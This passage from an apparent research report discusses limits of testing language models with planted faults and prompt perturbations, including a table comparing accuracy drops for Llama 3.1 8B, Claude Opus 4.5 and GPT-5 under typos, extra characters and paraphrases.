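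Results for planted faults may not hold for natural ones, both because on-policy and off-policy errors differ and because the mix of fault types may differ. Park and colleagues planted omissions, contradictions and invented details, and two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of a sample. Human readers noticed 69% of the contradictions but only 39% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in models' unaltered explanations, so an average over equal numbers of each type would overstate how often people notice real errors. Tests with planted template faults probably have a similar bias, because developers quickly fix faults that crash the pipeline, and those that remain in use mostly produce fluent replies and no error message.

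Finally, tests on small models poorly predict how frontier models will behave. A small model may lose more accuracy than a frontier model, or less. The table shows results from Romanou and colleagues for an 8-billion-parameter model and two frontier models from 2025. Each figure is the largest drop in accuracy within a group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Type of change | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
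|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words | 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 21.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Extra characters, the change most like a template fault, harmed the small model badly and the frontier models little. Typos harmed GPT-5 and Llama about equally, and paraphrases harmed GPT-5 more. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the drops include sampling noise. None of these changes altered the chat template itself, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. A team that plans to deploy a newer model needs to run the test on that model, with the template and extractor it will use.
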